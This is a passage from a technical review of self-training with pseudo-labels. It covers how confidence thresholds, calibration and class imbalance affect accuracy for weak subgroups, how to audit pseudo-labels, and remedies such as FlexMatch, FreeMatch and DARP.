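Self-training can help more when the initial labels are worse, provided their errors are random. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) analyses a linear classifier trained on labels of which a share *p* have been flipped at random. Retraining it on its own predictions can improve its accuracy, and the improvement becomes more significant as *p* approaches one half. Random flips partly cancel out, so the model's predictions can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. This doesn't contradict "the rich get richer", because a model's mistakes on an unfamiliar subgroup are usually in the same direction and don't cancel out.

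*Keep It on a Leash* (2025) proves that when pseudo-labels are added gradually, the error can fall during training if the share of wrong pseudo-labels falls or stays constant as the number of pseudo-labels grows. That share can fall overall but rise in a small subgroup, so anyone who relies on this condition should check it for each subgroup on a labelled sample.

Unlabelled examples may also be worth less in some subgroups, even without a feedback loop. Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, studied two classes that each form a round, bell-shaped cloud in *d* dimensions, with centres at a distance *s* from the midpoint between them. With *n*_L labelled and *n*_U unlabelled examples, and enough of both, the lowest worst-case excess error that any method can achieve is proportional to

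$$e^{-s^2/2}\,\frac{d}{s\,(n_L + s^2 n_U)}.$$

In this formula, one unlabelled example counts as much as *s*² labelled ones. If *s* is 1 in one subgroup and 0.2 in another, an unlabelled example is worth about one labelled example in the first and a twenty-fifth of one in the second, leaving constant factors aside. A subgroup whose classes overlap therefore gains less from the same amount of unlabelled data. The theorem implies that no method can improve on the rates of both supervised and unsupervised learning for this kind of data. However, Țifrea and colleagues found that self-training could outperform both supervised and unsupervised methods in experiments, because the rates ignore constant factors.

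The results of self-training also depend on each subgroup's share of the unlabelled data. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analysed a strong pretrained student that learns from a weaker teacher's pseudo-labels when one group is in the minority. With enough pseudo-labels, the student always improves on the teacher if the minority's share is the same in the labelled and unlabelled data. If the shares differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and can disappear. For example, if the minority makes up 10 percent of the labelled data, raising its share of the unlabelled data from 10 to 50 percent could reduce the gain. A confidence threshold can create a similar mismatch even when the shares start out equal, because it may accept fewer pseudo-labels from the minority.

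## How the confidence threshold changes what the model learns from

A teacher may be confident more often on one subgroup than on another, and its confidence may also be more reliable on that subgroup. So a single confidence threshold can give subgroups different coverage (the share of their unlabelled examples that pass) and different pseudo-label precision (the share of accepted labels that are correct).

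Take two new invented subgroups, with 8,000 unlabelled examples from A and 2,000 from B.

| Subgroup | Unlabelled examples | Coverage | Accepted | Precision | Wrong labels | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 80% | 6,400 | 97% | 192 | 80% | 91.4% |
| B | 2,000 | 30% | 600 | 70% | 180 | 20% | 8.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 70% | 7,000 | 94.7% | 372 | 100% | 100% |

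Overall precision is 94.7 percent, but B's accepted labels are wrong ten times as often as A's. Although B makes up less than a tenth of the accepted examples, it accounts for nearly half of the wrong labels.

B's share of the training data also shrinks. A subgroup's new share is its old share multiplied by its coverage and divided by the overall coverage, so B's share falls from 20 percent to 20 × 30/70, or 8.6 percent. This is selection shift, and it happens to any subgroup with below-average coverage, even if all of its accepted labels are right.

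Multiplying coverage by precision gives the share of a subgroup that enters training with a correct label, which is 77.6 percent for A and 21 percent for B. *MAST* (2026), a paper on detecting animal sounds, uses this product to describe how closely pseudo-labelled data match the data the model will be used on.

### What a higher threshold does

Raising the threshold can make B's labels less accurate, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is too low, and measured accuracy on the remaining predictions.

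For two classes, they define confidence as ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the predicted class. This is 0 when *p* is 50 percent and about 1.5 when *p* is 95 percent. The margin of a prediction equals its confidence if the prediction is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A classifier with threshold τ abstains on every margin between −τ and τ, so its accuracy on the rest is

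$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)},$$

where *F*(*m*) is the share of a group's examples with a margin of at most *m*. The numerator counts confident right answers, and *F*(−τ) counts confident wrong ones.

Jones and colleagues proved a rule for margins that follow a bell curve or another symmetric curve of a fairly general kind. Raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if that accuracy is at least 50 percent without a threshold, and lowers it otherwise. The table applies their formula to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 corresponds to a probability of 88 percent, and a threshold of 2 to 98 percent.

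| Average margin | Accuracy without a threshold | Coverage and precision at τ = 1 | Coverage and precision at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 70%, 99% | 31%, 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38%, 82% | 7%, 91% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33%, 32% | 5%, 23% |

If the three groups are the same size, raising the threshold increases the strongest group's share of accepted examples from half to 71 percent. The middle group's labels become more accurate but very scarce, while the weakest group's labels become scarcer and less accurate.

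Jones and colleagues then tested real models on five datasets, each with a feature that can mislead a classifier because it often accompanies one class:

- CelebA: hair colour in photographs, with gender as the misleading feature
- Waterbirds: water birds and land birds, with the background
- CheXpert-device: fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the presence of support devices
- CivilComments: toxic comments, with mentions of Christianity
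- MultiNLI: whether one sentence follows from another, with negation words

Each combination of a class and the misleading feature formed a group. Average accuracy rose with the threshold on all five datasets. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy started below 50 percent and, as the rule predicts, fell as the threshold rose. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

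On MultiNLI, accuracy improved for every group, but unequally. When the classifier abstained on half the examples, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next worst. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Part of such a gap exists before anyone applies a threshold. To isolate the threshold's effect, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a reference that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, ignoring groups. Suppose the teacher in the opening example is right on 90 percent of all A examples and 50 percent of all B examples. It is then right on 8,200 examples, of which the threshold keeps 6,628, and wrong on 1,800, of which it keeps 372. Random picking would give B about 808 right labels and 207 wrong ones, for a coverage of 51 percent and a precision of 80 percent. With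 the threshold, B's coverage was 30 percent and its precision was 70 percent, which is worse than the teacher's lower accuracy on B alone would explain.

The real classifiers also did much worse on the worst group than this reference did. To match the reference, the weak group must have many barely confident predictions, which a threshold removes first. If the weak group is 60 percent accurate and the others are 90 percent accurate, its density of predictions near zero confidence must be at least four times theirs. Jones and colleagues found in simulations that groups rarely meet this condition. When they used group labels to train models with similar accuracy across groups, higher thresholds helped all groups at more similar rates.

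These results all concern predictions at test time, and no student learned from those predictions. The findings on coverage and precision carry over to pseudo-labels if each subgroup's unlabelled examples resemble its test examples, so that the teacher's right answers have similar margins in both sets, and so do its wrong answers. Even then, the student loses accuracy only if it learns the wrong labels instead of correcting them from similar examples, or if it misses something it could have learned only from the rejected examples.

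The size of the effect may also differ. The five datasets all contain a known misleading feature, which probably makes the disparities larger than usual. But these models trained on many true labels, and a teacher with only four labels per class is more likely to fall below 50 percent accuracy on some subgroup.

### Shifts between classes

When the subgroups are classes, their shares can change in a second way, because a wrong pseudo-label moves an example from one class to another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, found that this makes pseudo-labels uneven even when the data are balanced. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labelled pictures per class and equal numbers of unlabelled pictures in each class. The pseudo-labels favoured some classes throughout training, most strongly early on.

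CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions, showed the same problem on ImageNet. It assigned more than 3,500 pictures to one class, about three times as many as the class contains.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to similarity between classes. FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, and the ImageNet classes that CLIP predicted least often tended to lie close to other classes in its internal representation. They also found that a higher threshold could make CLIP's labels less evenly distributed across classes, so there is a trade-off between label accuracy and class balance.

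The count and precision of each label can suggest that the wrong class is at risk. Suppose there are 1,000 planes and 1,000 ships. The threshold accepts 900 planes, all labelled "plane", and 600 ships, of which 400 are labelled "ship" and 200 "plane". The ships are more likely to lose accuracy, because a third of the accepted ships have the wrong label while every accepted plane has the right one. Yet precision makes planes seem to be the problem, because only 82 percent of the "plane" labels are right, compared with 100 percent of the "ship" labels.

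Scarce labels may explain part of the result on balanced data. In *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) trained a network on the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class, a hundred times as many as Wang and colleagues used. The network's first pseudo-labels for unlabelled animal images were close to balanced across those classes.

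When classes differ in size, pseudo-labels can exaggerate the difference. Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, which introduced a correction called DARP. They trained MixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 150 times the size of its smallest, and in the pseudo-labels the ratio was 1,046. The largest class had 3,000 unlabelled pictures and the smallest had 20. If the largest kept about 3,000 pseudo-labels, the smallest would have had only about 3.

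MixMatch has no confidence threshold, so this distortion came entirely from the predicted labels. A threshold can add to it by rejecting a larger share of the examples from rare classes. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on the rare classes was often lower than that of a model trained only on the labelled pictures.

More unlabelled pictures from the rare classes don't necessarily help. *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the largest class had 100 times as many labels as the smallest, but unlabelled pictures brought every class to the same total. A model trained with true labels on everything did much better than FixMatch, especially on the classes with few labels. In the two classes with the fewest labels, FixMatch correctly identified a smaller share of the pictures than a model trained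 only on the labelled pictures. The unlabelled data contained thousands of useful pictures from those classes, but the teacher mislabelled many of them because it had learned mostly from other classes.

Unlabelled data collected from the internet or sensors may contain things the model has no class for. Han and colleagues added unlabelled vehicles to the six-animal task. The model had to label each vehicle as an animal, and its first labels were already unevenly spread across the six classes. When all the unlabelled pictures were vehicles, the trained model assigned nearly all the vehicles to one animal class, along with many test pictures of the other five animals. Han and colleagues suggest that the imbalance keeps growing because there are no labelled vehicles to correct it.

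Balancing the labels doesn't make pictures from outside the known classes useful. Han and colleagues labeled each kind of vehicle as a different animal, using the best of ten random assignments. Accuracy was 75.99 percent, compared with 76.21 percent without the vehicles. In the same test on CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes and 50 unknown ones, accuracy fell from 58.68 to 50.52 percent. Such pictures can therefore hurt one subgroup through another, and an audit should count them separately.

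### Calibration within each subgroup

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a teacher were perfectly calibrated within every subgroup, at least 95 percent of each subgroup's accepted labels would be right at a threshold of 0.95, so B's precision of 70 percent would be impossible. But B's coverage could still be low, because a well-calibrated teacher should have low confidence on examples it often mislabels. Better calibration can improve the precision of accepted labels without removing selection shift.

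Good calibration on average doesn't guarantee good calibration within subgroups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) measures overconfidence in a model trained on survey data by subtracting accuracy from average confidence for each combination of ethnicity and education. The model was overconfident by 1.7 percentage points in one group and 11.6 in another. In nine groups, its average confidence stayed between 56 and 58 percent, while its accuracy ranged from 48 to 55 percent. Someone setting a threshold from confidence alone would see little difference between these groups.

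Intensive-care data show the problem with rare conditions. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models to recognise 25 medical conditions from patient records and chest X-rays. For their main model, the usual calibration error averaged about 2 percent across the conditions, but it averaged 49 percent among patients who had a given condition.

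The second figure overstates the problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on it. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients and the model gives every patient a probability of 10 percent. The model is calibrated, but among patients who have the condition the true rate is 100 percent, so the error is 90 percentage points. For pseudo-labels, it is more useful to group examples by predicted label, or by a subgroup such as a hospital, and compare confidence with accuracy within each group.

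Lechuga López and colleagues have stronger evidence from letting the models abstain on uncertain cases. They measured how well each model ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main model scored 0.739 on all patients but averaged 0.705 over a range of abstention thresholds, even though removing uncertain cases should have made the task easier. The scores became most unstable for conditions with high calibration error among affected patients, and few affected patients remained at extreme thresholds.

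A fixed threshold filters out less when the teacher is built on a large pretrained model. *CW-BASS v2* compared two teachers on Pascal VOC, a dataset for labeling every pixel of a photograph. The teacher built on the older ResNet-50 network assigned a confidence of at least 0.95 to 53 percent of pixels, compared with 98 percent for the one built on DINOv2. The DINOv2 teacher was also better calibrated on average.

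With 98 percent coverage, selection can't shift the large classes much, but a small class could still disappear. If a class has 1 percent of the pixels, all of them could fail the threshold and overall coverage could still be 98 percent. Lowering the threshold wouldn't easily recover such a class, because the DINOv2 teacher was markedly overconfident on the few pixels it scored below 0.95.

High confidence didn't always mean high precision. On ADE20K, which has more varied scenes, the DINOv2 teacher's confident labels were right for 98.4 percent of pixels in the labelled training pictures but only 89.3 percent in pictures it hadn't trained on. Estimating precision from the labelled training data therefore gives too high a figure, and the error may be largest in subgroups with few labels, because a model can easily memorise those labels.

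Liu and colleagues (CoVar) also found overconfidence at 0.95 on Pascal VOC. Their result differs from the favourable one for DINOv2, perhaps because the teachers or the stage of training differed. They found that raising the threshold made the labels more accurate but sharply reduced their number. When they plotted confidence against precision separately for common and rare classes, some confident predictions had low precision in both plots.

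### Auditing the pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label audit measures coverage and precision directly. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) ran one on 10,000 training photographs of the sky in seven classes. They hid most of the labels and used the rest to train a classifier built on a pretrained ResNet50. The classifier produced one round of pseudo-labels at a threshold of 0.95, then trained on both sets of labels. The researchers used the hidden labels only afterwards, to check the pseudo-labels, and repeated the experiment with five seeds at each of six label budgets.

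The table shows the smallest and largest budgets. Coverage refers to the true class, and precision to the predicted class.

| Sky type | Share of training pictures | Coverage, 1% labelled | Precision, 1% labelled | Coverage, 40% labelled | Precision, 40% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 21.5% | 71.5% | 99.3% | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| Altocumulus | 7.3% | 43.0% | 98.8% | 88.5% | 97.9% |
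| Cumulonimbus | 30.0% | 32.4% | 92.9% | 63.0% | 96.2% |
| Cumulus | 7.8% | 22.6% | 94.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Stratocumulus | 18.5% | 18.2% | 73.4% | 32.7% | 95.5% |
| Cirrus | 11.5% | 9.1% | 94.3% | 65.0% | 98.5% |
| Mixed | 3.5% | 4.3% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 97.2% |

With 1 percent of the labels, 94.6 percent of accepted pseudo-labels were correct overall. But only about 15 of the roughly 345 Mixed scenes passed the threshold in each run, and two thirds of the pictures labelled "Mixed" belonged to other classes. Clear sky made up 21.5 percent of all pictures but about 45 percent of the accepted ones.

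More labels largely solved the precision problem. With 40 percent of the pictures labelled, precision was above 95 percent in every class. Coverage stayed uneven, at 93.8 percent for Clear sky and 22.7 percent for Mixed, so selection shift remained even though most of the wrong labels were gone.

In the runs with 1 percent of the labels, 66.4 percent of the rejected pseudo-labels were right, so the threshold discarded about 4,300 correct labels per run. The teacher was right on about 76 percent of all the unlabelled pictures, accepted and rejected, but its test accuracy was only 63.5 percent. The test set has more Mixed scenes, but differences in class shares could explain at most 7 points of this 12.6-point gap. Auditing the unlabelled data can't replace testing the model on the population where people will use it.

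Despite their high precision, the pseudo-labels hardly improved accuracy. With 1 percent of the labels, accuracy rose from 63.5 to 64.6 percent. Bou Dagher and colleagues also gave the first model the same amount of extra training on the labelled pictures alone, and it reached 65.0 percent. Across the six label budgets, pseudo-labels changed accuracy by between −0.65 and +0.12 points relative to this control. The researchers' explanation is that the threshold mostly chose easy pictures that the model already classified well.

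Low coverage didn't always lower a class's score. At the 40 percent budget, the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, rose from 0.376 to 0.471 for Mixed scenes after pseudo-labelling. It fell slightly for Altocumulus, from 0.625 to 0.614, even though that class had much better coverage. These changes are measured against the first model rather than the extra-training control, and the scores varied across seeds, so extra training or chance may explain some of the changes. Telling whether pseudo-labelling harmed a subgroup requires that subgroup's test scores, because an audit shows only what entered training.

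Few people who use self-training have hidden labels to reveal, so they need to label a sample by hand:

1. After each round, save the teacher's pseudo-label and confidence for every unlabelled example. If the labels change with every batch, save a copy of the network at regular intervals and run it on the whole unlabelled set.
2. Draw a random sample from each subgroup, with accepted and rejected examples drawn separately. If a subgroup has only a few accepted examples, take all of them.
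3. Ask people to label the sample without seeing the pseudo-labels, and let them mark examples that belong to no class.
4. Keep these labels out of training.
5. Weight the accepted and rejected samples by their real shares when combining them.

Measuring coverage by hospital requires no hand-labelling if a record shows which hospital each slide came from. Measuring it by class does, because someone has to label the rejected pictures to find out how many are dogs, for example. The auditor can draw the sample by predicted class and then estimate the true classes from the hand labels. The auditor should also record which class each wrong label went to, because otherwise a problem with ships may be mistaken for a problem with planes.

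A hundred accepted examples per subgroup are enough to find large differences. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends a large held-out set and cautious limits such as the Clopper–Pearson interval when choosing a threshold. If 70 of B's 100 sampled labels are right, this interval runs from 60 to 79 percent, compared with 91 to 99 percent if 97 of A's are right. Distinguishing 95 from 97 percent accuracy would take far more labels.

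Sometimes no one has recorded the subgroups, and a second classifier has to predict who belongs to which. Turning its probabilities into firm labels can make a real difference between groups look smaller, as Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, shows for statistical estimates, even when the probabilities are well calibrated. In the simplest case, with no other variables in the analysis, the estimated difference equals the true one multiplied by

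$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{labelled as a member}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{labelled as a non-member}],$$

where *p* is the probability of membership. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.2, a true gap of 10 points between the groups will appear as 7. The auditor can calculate κ in advance from the probabilities alone. Kurbucz recommends using the probabilities themselves in the analysis instead of firm labels, unless they carry too little information to beat the small labelled sample.

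An audit of two invented subgroups, A and B, over three rounds might look like this. Each subgroup contains equal numbers of cats and dogs.

| Round | Subgroup | Coverage | Precision | Rejected labels that were right | Accepted labels that were "cat" | Share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80% | 97% | 62% | 50% | 91.4% |
| 1 | B | 30% | 70% | 41% | 65% | 8.6% |
| 2 | A | 88% | 97% | 47% | 51% | 88.7% |
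| 2 | B | 45% | 62% | 37% | 75% | 11.3% |
| 3 | A | 93% | 97% | 26% | 50% | 85.1% |
| 3 | B | 65% | 55% | 26% | 85% | 14.9% |

B's coverage more than doubles, and its share of the accepted data moves back towards 20 percent. But its precision falls, its labels shift towards "cat", and the teacher's accuracy on all of B, accepted and rejected, drops from 50 to 45 percent. This suggests confirmation bias. If B's coverage had stayed near 30 percent with a precision of 95 percent, selection shift would be the more likely explanation for a loss of accuracy on B.

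### Reruns that separate the causes

An audit can suggest a cause, but testing it requires changing one thing and retraining the model. Each rerun should start from the same baseline model, use the same number of training steps, and be repeated with several random seeds.

**True labels on the accepted examples.** This run uses the same accepted examples as the original run but replaces their pseudo-labels with true ones, so any improvement comes from removing wrong labels. In the example, wrong labels in A are mostly too rare to matter much, so hand-labeling B's 600 accepted examples may be enough. With FixMatch, the training code has to save the list of accepted examples and replay it.

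Weighting the accepted examples can restore each subgroup to its share of the unlabelled data. A's examples get a weight of 0.80/0.914, or 0.875, and B's get 0.20/0.086, or about 2.33. The weighting also gives B's wrong labels more influence, which raises the weighted share of wrong labels from 5.3 to 8.4 percent. The rerun therefore shows the effect of the lost share more clearly if it also uses true labels.

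Reweighting can't restore the kinds of examples that the threshold rejected. B's accepted examples are probably its easiest ones, and giving them more weight adds no hard ones. Another rerun can replace B's accepted examples with 600 randomly chosen examples from B with their true labels.

In a rerun with a frozen teacher, the first teacher labels everything once, and training uses those labels throughout. If B no longer loses accuracy, updating the labels was making things worse. If the loss remains, the first set of labels was bad enough to cause it. Freezing the teacher also fixes the set of accepted examples, so this rerun stops errors and coverage from growing at the same time. It also prevents any corrections that new labels would have brought.

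Invented results for B might look like this:

| Training run | B's test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples only, with extra training | 50% |
| Ordinary self-training | 45% |
| Self-training with a frozen teacher | 48% |
| Pseudo-labels, weighted to original shares | 43% |
| True labels on the accepted examples | 53% |
| True labels, weighted to original shares | 55% |
| True labels on randomly drawn examples from B, weighted to original shares | 59% |

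Wrong labels are the main problem here, since correcting them raises accuracy by 8 points. Restoring B's share raises accuracy by 2 points when the labels are right but lowers it by 2 when they are wrong. Drawing B's examples at random, instead of letting the threshold select the easy ones, adds another 4 points. Freezing the teacher recovers 3 of the 5 points that B lost. These differences don't have to add up, because each change can alter the effect of the others. Differences of 2 or 3 points need to be confirmed with the paired tests and repeated runs described earlier.

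## Reducing the harm to weak subgroups

The reruns in the previous section used true labels for the unlabelled data. People who need self-training don't have those labels, so a usable remedy has to change the labelled data, the choice of pseudo-labels, or the way the student learns from them. Some remedies use only the model's own predictions. Others require knowing how common each class is or which subgroup each example belongs to, and they can do harm if that information is wrong.

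### Balancing and adding labels

Zhu and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, balancing the data, on the eight race subgroups of the Jigsaw comments. Starting from the unbalanced run with 400 labels described earlier, they sampled small subgroups more often so that every subgroup had the same weight in training. They did this first for the labelled comments, then for the unlabelled ones too, and finally added labels. The table gives the benefit ratios in percent.

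| Subgroup (comments in the collection) | Unbalanced, 400 labels | Labelled data balanced, 400 | Both balanced, 400 | Both balanced, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Asian (466) | 24.7 | 28.2 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Toxic, Black (1,673) | 21.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Toxic, Latin (282) | 28.2 | 25.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Toxic, white (3,254) | −9.6 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
| Non-toxic, Asian (633) | 27.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
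| Non-toxic, Black (1,879) | −8.3 | −11.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Non-toxic, Latin (511) | −13.8 | −10.4 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| Non-toxic, white (2,652) | 29.5 | 3.7 | −7.4 | 20.0 |
| Standard deviation | 19.3 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 7.6 |

Balancing both sets reduced the number of subgroups with losses from three to one. The largest subgroup, toxic comments that mention white people, went from −9.6 to 40.6 percent. But non-toxic comments that mention white people, which had started with the highest ratio, went from 29.5 to −7.4 percent. A model that labeled more comments about white people as toxic would produce this pattern. The remaining loss may also amount to just two of the subgroup's roughly 142 test comments, because the ratio to two decimals, −7.41 percent, matches −2/27.

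With more labels, all the ratios were positive and their standard deviation halved. The number of labels is unclear because one table in the paper gives this result for 800 labels, while another gives it for 1,200 and lists a standard deviation of 11.7 for 800. Four of the eight ratios were lower than in the unbalanced run, but those subgroups weren't necessarily less accurate, because extra labels also improve the baseline model.

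Balancing gives existing labels more influence but adds no information. A random draw of 400 comments contains about 10 toxic ones that mention Latin people, and balancing counts each of them about five times. Labeling another 400 random comments would add only about 10 more, so it makes sense to collect extra labels from the small or weak subgroups instead.

Balancing the unlabelled comments requires knowing which ones are toxic, and those labels are missing. Zhu and colleagues call this setting impractical and use it to show the best that reweighting could do. Balancing only the labelled data achieved half of the reduction in spread for the race subgroups and 70 percent for the gender subgroups. On CIFAR-100 with a mild two-to-one imbalance, balancing both sets reduced the standard deviation only from 20.9 to 19.2.

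### Equal numbers of pseudo-labels

Some remedies change which pseudo-labels the student trains on without changing the labelled data. *DeCrisisMB* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the number of pseudo-labels per class matters separately from their accuracy. The task was to sort tweets about hurricanes into eight classes, such as urgent requests and reports of damage, with 10 labels per class. Plain pseudo-labelling reached 66.7 percent accuracy. Drawing the same number of pseudo-labels from each class at every step raised this to 73.4 percent, even though many of those labels were wrong. Deleting every wrong pseudo-label, which requires the true labels, gave 73.7 percent, and doing both gave 79.6 percent.

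Zou and colleagues conclude that the relative number of pseudo-labels matters as much as their accuracy. Their second dataset, of tweets about floods, wildfires and earthquakes, doesn't fully support this. On that dataset, equalizing the numbers of pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 4.1 points, while deleting wrong ones raised it by 10.2.

DeCrisisMB stores pseudo-labels in a memory bank and draws equally from each class. Equal draws suited these datasets because their eight classes were the same size. In a real emergency, expressions of sympathy might greatly outnumber requests for help, and equal draws would then show the model far too many requests.

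### A separate threshold for each class

With the settings that Dong and colleagues used, FlexMatch's confidence threshold for class *c* is

$$\tau(c) = 0.95\,\frac{x_c}{2-x_c}.$$

Here *x*ₖ is the number of confident predictions for class *k* divided by the number for the class with the most. A class with 80 percent as many as the top class gets a threshold of 0.63, and one with half as many gets 0.32. The formula doesn't use true labels, so it lowers the threshold for a class with few confident predictions whether the model under-predicts that class or the class is rare.

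With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5. If one class has fewer than about 69 percent as many confident predictions as the other, its threshold falls below 0.5 and every prediction of that class is accepted. This may explain why FlexMatch overshot in the face study, where men became the group with worse results. If a quarter of the starting classifier's confident predictions on the training photographs were "female", as on the test faces, the threshold for that class would have started at 0.19.

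FreeMatch (2022) also lets the general level of the threshold change. As Zou and colleagues present it, training begins with a low threshold that rises with the model's average confidence:

$$\tau_t = m\,\tau_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\overline{\max p}, \qquad \tau_t(c) = \frac{\bar p_t(c)}{\max_{c'} \bar p_t(c')}\;\tau_t.$$

In these formulas, $\overline{\max p}$ is the average confidence in the current batch, *m* sets how slowly the threshold changes, and $\bar p_t(c)$ is a running average of the probability the model gives class *c* on unlabelled data. If τₜ is 0.90 and a class averages 0.05 while the leading class averages 0.15, the weaker class gets a threshold of 0.30. Zou and colleagues found that this evened out the pseudo-labels but made them less accurate.

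Results for such thresholds are good on average but uneven. When Chen and colleagues trained networks from scratch with four labels per class, FlexMatch beat FixMatch by 8.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.5 on CIFAR-10. But on photographs of house numbers, FlexMatch's accuracy was only 89.6 percent, compared with 96.5 for FixMatch. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 also dropped by more than 6 percent late in training.

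Guo, Huang and Li (2026), in *When Noise Meets Long-Tail*, argue that thresholds based only on a model's own predictions can't tell a well-learned class from one that the model predicts too often. They therefore use two signals:

$$\tau(c) = \tau_0 - \lambda_D\,(1-A_c) + \lambda_B\left(\frac{P^u_c}{P^l_c}-1\right).$$

*A*ₖ is the model's accuracy on labelled examples of class *k*, so a difficult class gets a lower threshold. *P*ᵘ is the class's share of the predictions on unlabelled data and *P*ˡ is its share of the labelled data, so a class that the model predicts too often gets a higher threshold. The default weights are 0.1 for difficulty and 0.05 for over-prediction. Suppose τ₀ is 0.95 and the model gets 40 percent of a class right. The threshold is then 0.865 if *P*ᵘ is half of *P*ˡ, and 0.94 if *P*ᵘ is twice *P*ˡ. With these weights, no threshold can fall more than 0.15 below τ₀, whereas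 FlexMatch's thresholds can fall almost to zero.

Guo and colleagues used this rule to outline objects in noisy sonar images, with 2 percent of the images labelled. The table separates rare and common classes. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

| Threshold | Rare: share found | Rare: precision | Rare: overlap | Common: overlap |
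|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 62.5% | 77.6% | 50.0% | 72.8% |
| Adjusted for difficulty | 77.1% | 79.2% | 62.6% | 73.5% |
| Adjusted for over-prediction | 76.3% | 79.7% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Adjusted for both | 86.4% | 84.0% | 73.9% | 75.4% |

The precision of the rare classes' pseudo-labels rose from 57 to 89 percent even as their coverage rose from 82 to 90 percent, presumably because improving the student also improved the teacher. Average overlap across all classes was only 61.9 percent, lower than for either the rare or the common classes, so some classes outside both groups must do much worse.

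The rule has two weak points. A network can memorise a rare class's few labelled examples, so *A*ₖ may approach 100 percent even though the network still does poorly on new images of that class. The over-prediction signal is also reliable only if each class is equally common in the labelled and unlabelled data.

### Correcting the labels themselves

Thresholds decide which predictions to keep, but they can't turn a wrong "plane" into a "ship". DARP, the method that Kim and colleagues introduced, changes the pseudo-labels until their totals match the true class frequencies. It works on soft pseudo-labels, which spread their probability over the classes, and solves

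$$\min_{y}\sum_{m} w_m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_m \,\|\, q_m) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_m y_m(k)=M_k,\quad \sum_k y_m(k)=1.$$

Here *q*ₘ is the original pseudo-label of example *m*, *y*ₘ is the corrected one, and *M*ₖ is the number of unlabelled examples in class *k*. *D*_KL measures how far the correction moves a label. The weight *w*ₘ is larger for confident predictions, so DARP changes those pseudo-labels less.

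For example, suppose a model sees two pictures of cats and two of dogs, and gives them "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, which add up to 3.15 cats instead of 2. With equal weights, the corrected probabilities are 0.80, 0.65, 0.32 and 0.23, so the labels of the last two pictures change from "cat" to "dog". If the first picture actually showed a husky, it would still be labeled "cat" after the correction.

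On CIFAR-10 with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, DARP raised FixMatch's average accuracy across classes from 71.5 to 75.5 percent. The geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one class does very badly, rose from 66.8 to 73.0. Kim and colleagues start correcting pseudo-labels only after 40 percent of training, because earlier ones are too unreliable. DARP adds at most 20 percent to the running time.

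The difficulty is knowing *M*ₖ. If the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same source, we can estimate it from the class shares in the labelled data. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues estimate the shares from the model's error rates. Suppose the model labels 90 percent of cats and 30 percent of dogs as "cat", and it predicts 600 cats among 1,000 unlabelled pictures of cats and dogs. If *c* is the true number of cats, then 0.9*c* + 0.3(1,000 − *c*) = 600, so *c* is 500. They measured the error rates on 10 labelled examples per class, which gives only a rough estimate. If the model actually mistook 20 percent of dogs for cats, *c* would be 571.

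Their experiments also show how wrong assumptions about class frequencies affect ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch that rescales pseudo-labels towards the assumed frequencies. Throughout the table, the largest class has 100 times as many labels as the smallest, but the unlabelled data vary. Accuracy is the average across classes.

| Training | Unlabelled data 50 to 1 | Unlabelled data equal | Unlabelled data 1 to 100 |
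|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| ReMixMatch, frequencies copied from the labelled data | 75.1% | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| ReMixMatch, estimated frequencies | 77.0% | 85.0% | 75.3% |
| The same with DARP | 77.4% | 89.7% | 80.1% |

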